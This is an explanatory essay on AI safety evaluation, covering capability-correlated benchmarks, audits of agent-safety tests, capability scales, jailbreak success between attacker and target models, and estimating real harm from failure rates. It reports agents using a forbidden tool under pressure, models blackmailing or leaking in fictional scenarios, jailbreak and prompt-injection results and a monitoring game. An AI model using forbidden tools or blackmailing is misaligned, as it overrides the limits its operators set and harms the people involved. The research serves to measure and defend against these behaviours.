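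The base models help here because they have not had the safety training that chat models get. Their scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA still had a correlation of about 70% with capability, so the second premise looks sound for those two benchmarks. On jailbreaks, the more capable base models complied with harmful requests much more often, probably because small base models write answers too poor to count as successes, much as weak web agents fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. Chat training seems to have removed much of this trend, since the correlation for human-written jailbreaks was −79.2% in base models but only −31.4% in chat models. This is evidence that the training improved safety separately from capability, which the chat model results alone would not show.

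Newer benchmarks of behaviour give the second premise less support. In *PropensityBench* (2025), an agent has a task, a permitted tool that keeps returning errors and a forbidden tool that would finish the job. Up to 12 messages then add pressure, for example by bringing a deadline closer. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's Chatbot Arena rating and its use of the forbidden tool was only about 0.10. When asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so a test of whether they knew the rules would have given all of them nearly full marks.

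*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) scores the advice that 15 recent models give to people whose circumstances rule out the obvious options, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. One score measures whether the person could act on the advice, and another measures how safe it would be to follow. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, the first score rose by 0.71 on a five-point scale, while the safety score fell by 0.09. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow capability, but they use "capability" to mean the first score, not general ability.

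Their published results are more mixed than that. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.87 across all 15 models, but only about 0.17 among the eight whose advice was easiest to act on. Eight models are too few for a reliable figure. The correlation across all 15 is high because they include very weak models, whose advice is both useless and dangerous, so it is of little use to a developer comparing two leading models.

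The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that a raw gain on a benchmark like TruthfulQA, between models of different capability, doesn't show safety progress distinct from general capability gains. Such progress may still have occurred.

### Safer models and credit for safety work

Safety gains that come from general capability still protect people. If an old medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 4% of cases, and a new one does so in 1% only because it knows more pharmacology, patients are still safer with the new one.

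TruthfulQA also isn't equivalent to a capability test, despite the 81.2% correlation. Squaring the correlation gives 0.66, so capability ranks account for about two thirds of the variation in TruthfulQA ranks. Two equally capable models can therefore still differ considerably in how often they repeat misconceptions.

Both points are right, but neither defeats the argument, which is about how much credit safety work deserves. How safe a model is and how much of that safety came from safety work are different questions. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know its failure rate, while a funder evaluating a research programme needs to know what the programme added. A developer who announces that its safety research has cut misinformation is crediting the research, and a better TruthfulQA score alone can't support that claim.

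Absolute and capability-relative metrics can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new model's extra capability would have raised its rate of sycophantic answers by ten percentage points, but better training reduced that increase by six. The new model's rate is still four points higher than its predecessor's, even though the training reduced sycophancy.

Greater capability can also reduce one danger while increasing another. The strongly negative WMDP correlations mean that more capable models knew more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A model with fewer misconceptions but more weapons knowledge could pose a higher total risk than a less capable one.

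adamk and colleagues draw a practical lesson about where to spend effort. If a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, they would leave it to capability researchers and have safety researchers work on problems that will persist. This is reasonable for a long-term research budget, though less so for a company with users today, who may come to harm before the next generation arrives. It also relies on correlations that can change. TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and adamk and colleagues expect sycophancy to change in a similar way.

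*Safetywashing* expresses the hope that researchers will find training techniques that make safety improve along with capability. But if every developer adopted such a technique, the safety benchmark would start to correlate strongly with capability, and the paper's method would flag it as a tool for safetywashing. shash42 expected this to happen to WMDP if developers of advanced models began removing weapons knowledge. adamk's answer is to calculate correlations only among models with similar training, and *Safetywashing* recommends rechecking benchmarks as new techniques come into use.

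### An audit of agent benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested whether one agent-safety score can stand in for another when a developer is choosing a model. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on several benchmarks, and 18 completed the main three. R-Judge tests whether a model can judge if agents' recorded actions are safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in what it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks.

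The benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. The table shows four of them on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of safe records that a model labeled safe.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

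Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can do well without refusing anything. The three benchmarks measure different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues don't treat the disagreement as a fault in any of them. But companies that use different benchmarks to choose a model could end up with very different models.

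Wang and colleagues' first results, on seven models, suggested that models better at recognising safe behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between the R-Judge column and AgentHarm. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model correlation is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out.

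The audit also compared capability, measured by the average of two exams (MMLU and GPQA), with behaviour outside the three benchmarks. More capable models did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). They did worse in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding these acts. When Wang and colleagues added 19 models, for a total of 40, this correlation weakened to −0.16. The 95% intervals for −0.44, −0.16 and the change between them all include zero, so it is still unclear whether capability makes this behaviour better or worse.

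Models with similar capability scored very differently for avoiding blackmail and leaks. Among three with nearly the same exam results, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the more capable ones behaved better in these scenarios (correlations of 0.71 and 0.59), but among Qwen's and Mistral's, they behaved worse (−0.90 and −1.00). Each correlation is based on only four to eight models. Four models would fall into exactly reversed order by chance one time in 24, so Mistral's −1.00 is weaker evidence than it seems.

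Differences between developers may also explain conflicting findings on jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were somewhat easier to jailbreak, while Panfilov and colleagues found them harder to jailbreak in their pairings experiment. In *Safetywashing*, a Mistral model has the highest capability score, and the company's Mistral Large had the lowest jailbreak safety of the 41 models in the later audit. The smallest Llama 2 model has a below-average capability score, and the Llama 2 series resisted attacks so well that Panfilov and colleagues left it out of their trend. A group that combines capable models with light safeguards and weaker models with heavy ones will show a negative correlation between capability and jailbreak safety, even if greater capability makes each developer's models slightly harder to jailbreak.

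The scoring rule matters as much as the choice of models. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while the share of safe records correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. Neither measure is good alone, and a program that calls every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a metric sound either, since a program that calls every record safe gets a perfect score on the second measure.

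### What adjusting for capability removes

Wang and colleagues calculated capability-adjusted scores by converting scores to ranks, fitting a line that predicts safety rank from capability rank, and taking each model's difference from the line. If a model is predicted to rank eighth in safety but ranks third, it gets credit for five places.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the part of a model's score that capability didn't predict on one test was related to the same part on another. For AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, the correlation after adjustment was 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Capability doesn't explain this link, since it had almost no relationship with the jailbreak results (0.08 among the original models). Both tests probably measure willingness to comply with harmful requests. The researchers therefore take the result as a sign that the two tests agree, and don't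 claim that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

Adjusting a safety score for exam results can remove only the capabilities that the exams measure. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning on written questions, but an agent's safety score may depend more on planning or tool use. The adjusted score still reflects those abilities, which can be mistaken for safety. Capability scales can also give different results, so the adjustment can depend on which scale the researcher uses.

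Even a good exam measures capability with some error, and that error has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose two safety scores each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If researchers could adjust for true capability, this would fall to zero. But suppose 30% of the variation in their exam scores is noise. The square of each safety score's correlation with the exam is then 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.448, and the correlation after adjustment is

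(0.64 − 0.448) / (1 − 0.448) ≈ 0.35.

The two tests share nothing beyond capability, but they still seem to. Researchers would usually dismiss a correlation of 0.35 as noise with 19 models, but with 200 it would almost always be statistically significant. In simulations of psychological research, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false positives were most common when samples were large and measures were moderately reliable. In some cases, the false positive rate approached 100%. Adding more models to a safety audit therefore won't solve the problem unless the measure of capability improves too.

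Adjusting for capability can also remove real safety gains. If developers put more safety work into their most capable models, as shash42 suggested, the fitted line attributes the results of that work to capability, and the adjustment subtracts them. The same happens when safety work succeeds by making a model more knowledgeable. A developer might teach a chatbot more pharmacology specifically to stop it recommending dangerous doses. If that training also raises the chatbot's exam scores, the adjustment subtracts part of the safety gain.

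Statistics can't show which of these explanations is true. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, a paper on medical statistics, explains that a variable may distort the relationship between two others or be the means by which one affects the other. The correlations can be identical in both cases, and researchers use the same test for both. In one of the paper's examples, salt intake could either distort the relationship between calorie intake and blood pressure or be the means by which calorie intake affects blood pressure.

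Adjusting a score for capability also leaves it a fixed-test result if every model faced the same attacks. If robustness depends only on the gap between attacker and target, as in the median curve from the pairings experiment, the adjusted gain is zero and the matched failure rate is flat, so the two metrics agree. They diverge if capability barely protects a model but makes attackers much stronger, as the results of the AISI and Gray Swan contest suggest it might. Without better safeguards, the adjusted gain is then still about zero, but the matched failure rate rises with every generation. The adjusted score can therefore show that safety work has added nothing without showing that defenders are falling behind attackers.

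A developer can avoid most of the statistical trouble by training two copies of the same model, one with a safety technique and one without it, and comparing them on the same tests. Any difference in results comes from the technique, whether it works through knowledge or some other way, and the developer can check separately whether general capability changed. Ren and colleagues accept that this works but doubt that people will keep doing it. They note that early research on corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. They also cite BBQ Disambiguated, a question set whose creators present it as a comparison for their real test of bias. Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result anyway, and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

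## How the choice of capability scale changes the verdict

A researcher who matches attackers to targets, or adjusts safety scores for capability, first has to put a number on capability. Suppose an attacker scores 60% on MMLU-Pro, the exam from the pairings experiment, and its target scores 70%. A second attacker scores 89% and faces a target that scores 99%. Both attackers trail by ten points. The median jailbreak curve uses logits, which stretch out scores near 100%, and in logits the first attacker trails by 0.44 and the second by 2.50. The predicted success rates are

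1/(1 + e^(0.79 + 1.73 × 0.44)) ≈ 17%

1/(1 + e^(0.79 + 1.73 × 2.50)) ≈ 0.6%.

An attacker would have to score about 98.5% to trail a 99% target by only 0.44 logits. So whether two gaps are the same size depends on the scale used to measure them.

The choice of scale does not matter when attacker and target have equal scores. If both score 80%, the gap is zero in points, in logits and on any other scale that keeps the scores in the same order. A test at matched capability therefore depends on which exam the tester picks but not on the unit. Rank correlations don't depend on the unit either, because they use only the order of the scores. Any claim about the size of a gap, or how fast it is growing, does depend on the unit.

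### What a difference of one unit means

Researchers use several kinds of scale. One is a composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI fits to the results of many benchmarks.

| Scale | What one unit means | What can change its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | One more right answer per 100 questions | How hard the remaining questions are |
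| Logit of a benchmark score | Odds of a right answer multiplied by 2.7 | Mistakes in the exam |
| First principal component | One step in the direction along which the models differ most | The choice of models and tests |
| Elo rating | Odds of winning multiplied by 1.006 | The game, or the people voting |
| ECI | A twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 | The benchmarks and the assumed curve |
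| Parameter count | One more adjustable number in the model | Better training methods |

Elo has the clearest unit. As *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains, a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, scaled so that adding 400 points multiplies strength by ten. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) relates this to effort, equating ten times as many independent attempts at a task with a gain of exactly 400 points. Suppose a model makes eleven attempts, each equally likely to be the best, and one player gets ten of them while another gets the last. The first player has the best attempt ten times out of eleven, which gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 400-point lead.

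A rating still reflects only the comparisons that produced it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Anthropic led the Arena voting site in March 2026 with 1,503 points, and DeepSeek had 1,424. That lead means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. If voters mostly ask questions that both models answer well, they will choose almost at random, and the ratings will be close even if the models differ greatly on harder work.

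The ECI grew out of work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model of capability C scores

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The fit finds all three quantities at once, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so equal gains on two benchmarks can represent very different gains in capability.

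The capability scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5's capability was 2.65 in the original paper and is 150 on the current index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values meaningless but describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on it.

The Intelligence Index, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of test scores. VentureBeat reports that version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro and two other popular tests. On version 3, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 70, according to AIgazine. On version 4.0, Gemini scored 48 and Claude scored 49. The models had not changed, but their ranking had, so a tester who used the index to decide which was the stronger attacker would have switched from Gemini to Claude.

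Parameter count is a tolerable measure of capability within one family of models trained the same way, such as the Llama models in the lie-detector training experiments, but a poor one across years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. The model size needed is likely to fall too, and a small new model can beat a large old one. Developers also often keep the sizes of closed models secret.

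### A gap that shrinks on one metric and grows on another

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. In their setting, every developer benefits from better chips and algorithms, but only frontier developers also spend more on training each year. Effective computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, grows by a factor of a each year for the low-budget developer and by a larger factor, b, for the frontier developer. If a metric gives performance P(C) at computation C, then after t years the gap is

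P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero on any metric with an upper limit, because both developers approach the same limit. On a metric with no upper limit, the gap shrinks to zero only if P grows more slowly than log log C (assuming that P's growth eventually becomes regular). The boundary is log log C because the logarithms of the two developers' computation grow roughly as t log b and t log a. The ratio of these logarithms approaches a constant, so taking logarithms again leaves a constant gap. On a metric that rises in step with log C, the gap widens forever.

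The gap between two models can shrink on one capability scale while growing on another. Suppose error rates fall as a power of computation, and the frontier developer's error rate falls twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Engineers sometimes count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four.

| | Low-budget model | Frontier model | Gap in score | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
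| Earlier | 90% | 99% | 9 points | 1 |
| Later | 99% | 99.99% | 0.99 points | 2 |

The exam scores suggest that the low-budget model would become a better match for the frontier model. But the jailbreak curve, if it can be extrapolated this far, predicts that the low-budget model's success rate at attacking the frontier model would fall from 0.7% to about 0.02%.

Fogelson and colleagues find the same split in the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If a task fails whenever any step fails, and each step has error rate ε, the horizon is about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the horizon from 69 steps to 693, and the horizon has no upper limit.

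With their illustrative constants, the frontier model's horizon is one hour in early 2025 and the low-budget model's is about 21 minutes. By the start of 2030, the horizons would be about 318 hours and 8 hours. Over the same period, the gap in success on one-hour tasks would shrink from 21 percentage points to 13. They call these stylised estimates. The theorems describe only the long run, so a gap that eventually closes may first widen for years.

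The right metric depends on what someone needs the model to do. If a dangerous task has a fixed threshold, such as reproducing a known software flaw, Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to reach it eventually. An old model with frozen safeguards is similar, because attackers need only enough ability to break that model. For a developer's newest model, whose defences may keep improving, how far the attacker lags behind matters more, and an exam score with a ceiling can hide that gap.

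### The argument that capability has no natural unit

In the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure can show how much more capable one model is than another. That would require an interval scale, on which equal steps always represent equal amounts, as degrees do for temperature. The score would have to closely track the ability being tested, and that ability would have to closely track what people care about. Looser relationships are enough to preserve order, so a student who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but the scores don't show that the first student is 50% better.

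Fitted indexes have the same weakness, because the assumed curve determines the intervals. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and that it fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864). In the opening example, going from 60% to 70% takes as much capability as going from 89% to 99% if the curve is a straight line, but the second step is nearly six times as large if it is S-shaped. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

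Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis thinks they give absurd results when used to measure capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the update to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this result, but then the choice of scale rests on intuition about which advances were large.

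The same doubt applies to trends in capability. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. Lewis notes that benchmark designers were introducing many reasoning tests at that time, just as companies were developing reasoning models. Lewis also notes that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The apparent acceleration could therefore come partly from the new tests. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the statistical model may have corrected properly for the change in benchmarks.

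### Prediction as a test of a scale

One commenter replied that scientists and engineers list the outcomes they need and what they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking whether it still works. On this view, researchers can justify a capability scale by showing that it predicts outcomes for AI models they did not use to fit it.

Ho and colleagues tested whether a capability score that combines many benchmarks can predict METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The result is good evidence that combining benchmarks helps, though the test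 was fairly easy because the held-out models came from the same period as those used to fit the line.

Predicting later models is harder. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived. The jailbreak curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted has passed a test on new models, but only for targets stronger than their attackers.

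Testing predictions can also help researchers choose a unit for a particular purpose. If jailbreak success depends on the gap in logits, an attacker at 60% should do as well against a target at 70% as an attacker at 98.5% does against one at 99%. If it depends on the gap in percentage points, the attacker at 60% should instead do as well as an attacker at 89% does against a target at 99%. An experiment with enough pairings, and targets with similar safety training, could distinguish between these two hypotheses.

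This answers part of Lewis's objection. Lewis accepts that Elo works well for games, where being good is nearly the same as winning. A jailbreak attempt is also a contest with a winner, so a scale that predicts who wins has a meaningful unit there. But it doesn't follow that the same unit measures general capability, or that it would work for deception or oversight.

### When every model scores near the top

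By 2026, many of the older exams could no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls this saturation and measures it on 60 popular benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of them showed high or very high saturation. Age was only a weak predictor of saturation. The rate was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

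Developers have also stopped publishing some of the old scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU result for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though it notes that developers may omit a score for reasons other than saturation. The current Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does not include MMLU-Pro either. A researcher who wants to place new models on the jailbreak curve may have to run the old benchmark on them first.

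Even then, small errors in measured scores have large effects near the top of the scale. Suppose a target and an attacker both score 98%, but the attacker's true score is 99%. The curve predicts a 31% success rate from the measured score and 60% from the true one. If both had scored 60%, the same one-point error would change the prediction only from 31% to 33%.

Mistakes in the exam distort the result more. If faulty questions limit scores to 92%, an attacker at 80% and a target at 90% are 0.81 logits apart on raw scores, but 1.91 apart once each score is divided by 92%. With the curve unchanged, the predicted attack success rate falls from 10% to under 2%. The forecast that human red-teamers will lose their effectiveness depends on scores near the top of the scale, where this distortion occurs.

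Harder tests are the usual remedy, and a fitted index can connect them to the old ones if enough models have taken both. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models with only very high or very low results.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests another remedy, which is to look at how models solve questions that they all get right. A judge model compares two models' correct solutions, and the researchers use older models of known ability to convert its verdicts into capability estimates. For 16 later models, the squared prediction error was about a fifth of what it would have been if each were assumed to be as capable as the average older model.

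The method was less reliable in other periods. In maths and science, it failed to beat that simple assumption in four of ten periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models. The method also relies on models' written reasoning. Hiding that reasoning raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. This is a problem for outside testers because developers of closed models don't consistently release the reasoning.

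### General ability and skill at the task

Even a perfect scale of general capability could give equal scores to two models that differ in the skills an attack needs. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. They cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and maths. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its own domain. An attacker trained only to write jailbreaks would be such a model.

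Special training seems to have had limits so far, as Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. They also suggest that the amount of computation spent on safety training might measure a target's resistance better than an exam does, but developers rarely disclose that figure.

Overseers with greater general ability were rated barely higher in the Backdoor Code game that Engels and colleagues ran, so a company that replaced its monitor with a much more capable model might gain little at that task.

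Testers could measure the relevant skill directly, for example by running each candidate attacker against a standard set of reference targets and rating it by the results. The set would have to exclude the model under test, because a rating based partly on attacks against that model would make the prediction circular. Once every attacker can break the reference targets, the results no longer distinguish between attackers, so testers would have to add harder targets while the old ones could still separate some of them.

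## From failure rates to actual harm

Failures harm people regardless of how the attacker's capability compares with the model's. A hospital that loses its patient records to an AI-assisted break-in suffers the same harm whether or not the two were evenly matched. A matched failure rate can also stay at 30% while the number of victims doubles, because the rate doesn't depend on how many attacks occur. Someone who wants to know whether AI is hurting more people each year needs an absolute measure of how much failure actually occurs in the world.

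Even a perfectly accurate failure rate is only one part of that measure. Expected harm is

opportunities × probability of failure × severity.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of uses and people use it a million times a month, so it fails 10,000 times a month. A year later, a better model fails on only 0.1% of uses, but people use it 100 million times a month, so it fails 100,000 times. The developer can truthfully report a tenfold improvement in the failure rate, even though users encounter ten times as many failures. Keeping failures at 10,000 a month would have required a rate of 0.01%. If the average failure also does three times as much damage, because people trust the new model with more important work, expected harm has risen 30-fold.

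A rising total shows that more people are getting hurt, but they wouldn't necessarily be safer without the product. If the extra 99 million uses would otherwise have gone to a rival chatbot that fails 1% of the time, the new model prevented about 891,000 failures. More uses also bring more benefits.

### Estimating harm from attacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to deliberate misuse. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI.

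A model can add harm by increasing any of the three factors, and modest help can have a large effect when an attack has several stages. If an attack has four stages and each succeeds half the time, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. A model that raises the success rate of each stage to 70% raises the overall rate to 24%. If it also lets twice as many people try, the number of successful attacks rises almost eightfold.

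Harm also depends on how a company releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower if the developer vets its customers. It can be higher than 1 if people can download the model, since they can then copy it and remove its safeguards.

The inputs to a harm estimate are hard to find. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this damage by 0.2% would add $1 billion a year on the central estimate, with a range of $200 million to $2 billion across the interval. They describe their attack volumes, success probabilities and exposure factors as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any figure.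 Testers can measure a failure rate far more precisely than anyone can estimate the resulting harm, which helps explain why developers publish so many failure rates.

### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Most safety benchmarks don't measure severity. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) use the share of passes and failures as their main or only result. Such a benchmark can count an insult and a working bomb recipe as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

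Grading severity isn't always enough to calculate harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, a failure rated 4 may be far more than twice as bad as one rated 2. In their example, Yu and colleagues had experts convert the four levels of a clinical scale to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the top level counts ten times as much as the second lowest.

The example concerns chatbots' responses to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. That rate doesn't account for audience size, severity, or how far each response fell short. The estimated burden of potential harm, which does, was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Yu and colleagues assume that ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many of these teenagers as Claude does. Since the burden differs by less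 than the audience, Sonnet 5's potential harm per conversation must have been about 1.4 times GPT-5.6 Sol's.

These figures are illustrative and depend on assumptions about how often teenagers use each product. The AI judge agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items. Yu and colleagues warn that the burden doesn't estimate how many people come to harm.

A failure rate can also be converted into money. One calculation starts with GPT-4 Turbo, which failed on 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright requests. It assumes that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, that 1% of queries are relevant attacks, that 0.2% of infringements lead to litigation, and that the average award is $31,591. Multiplying these by the failure rate gives about $14,000 a year. A platform with 100 times as many queries would face about $1.4 million at the same failure rate. These figures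 estimate the company's liability rather than the harm to authors, because an infringement that nobody sues over counts as zero.

### A 40% jailbreak rate with no usable harm

Some jailbreaks that count as successful do no damage. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, seeking help with explosives, phishing and hacking. An AI judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, and a different judge counted 60.9% of those on GPT-4o. One of the researchers then read every response counted as successful, looking for concrete steps that someone could follow. The researcher found such steps in none of Claude's 90 responses and in 103 of GPT-4o's 137, or 45.8% of all attacks on that model.

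Claude's 40% came largely from a judge that gave credit for engaging with a request. Claude often refused in a structured way, and the judge wrongly scored that structure as compliance.

The figure of zero depends on one reader, who judged each response once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders using the StrongREJECT scheme rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's responses as harmful. That scheme gives credit for partial compliance, so its rates should be somewhat higher than the reader's. All three rated more of GPT-4o's responses as harmful, between 13.6% and 44.0%.

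The original judge therefore overstated harm from Claude at least threefold, and there may have been none. It overstated harm from GPT-4o by only about a third, so no single correction would fix both rates.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in some older industries set numerical limits on how often failures can occur, according to their severity. US and European aviation regulators require any system failure that could destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They allow a failure that would seriously injure or kill a few people about once in 10 million flight hours, and one that would make the crew's job much harder about once in 100,000.

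Regulators derived the strictest limit from accident records. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these accidents. For new designs to do no worse, all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could cause a serious accident, and they divided the limit equally among them, allowing each at most once per billion flight hours.

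The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the other dangers people face. A nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to either its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying of cancer. The commission's staff also use a more practical target of less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. These goals guide regulation, but individual plants don't have to prove they meet them.

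The limits are still rates, so they don't cap total harm. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the same limit allows twice as many crashes. A regulator would have to halve the permitted rate to keep the number of crashes level, just as the chatbot's developer would have to keep cutting its failure rate as use grows.

### The evidence a limit demands

If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests.

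On this basis, an airliner would have to fly for 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to show that it meets its limit, which would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If an aircraft has three independent systems and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation is wrong if one fire or software error can disable all three, so engineers have to search for shared causes of failure.

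Layers of AI safeguards are rarely independent. Suppose a model and a separate classifier each miss one harmful request in 1,000. If their mistakes were unrelated, one harmful request in a million would get past both. But disguising a request to get it past the model may also get it past the classifier. If a tenth of the requests that get past the model also get past the classifier, one in 10,000 gets past both.

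Direct testing can work for common failures. The table uses Kaur's calculations to show the chance that a model would have no failures on 520 prompts, the size of a popular benchmark, and how many prompts would reduce that chance to 5%.

| True failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 299 |
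| 0.1% | 100,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A developer who wants to show that a product fails fewer than 10,000 times in 100 million uses needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 tests.

The number of tests should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator needs 915 tests without a failure to distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails half as often. If the unsafe model fails 0.01% of the time, the number rises to about 92,000. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as a practical maximum and calculates that, for failures rarer than about 1.4 in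 100,000, even that many tests without a failure would not double the odds in favour of the safer model. Developers would need some other kind of evidence for harms that rare.

For rare harms, one failure is much more informative than a clean result. If the failure rate is 0.01% and the test has 520 prompts, a single harmful answer provides about 26 times as much evidence as no harmful answers.

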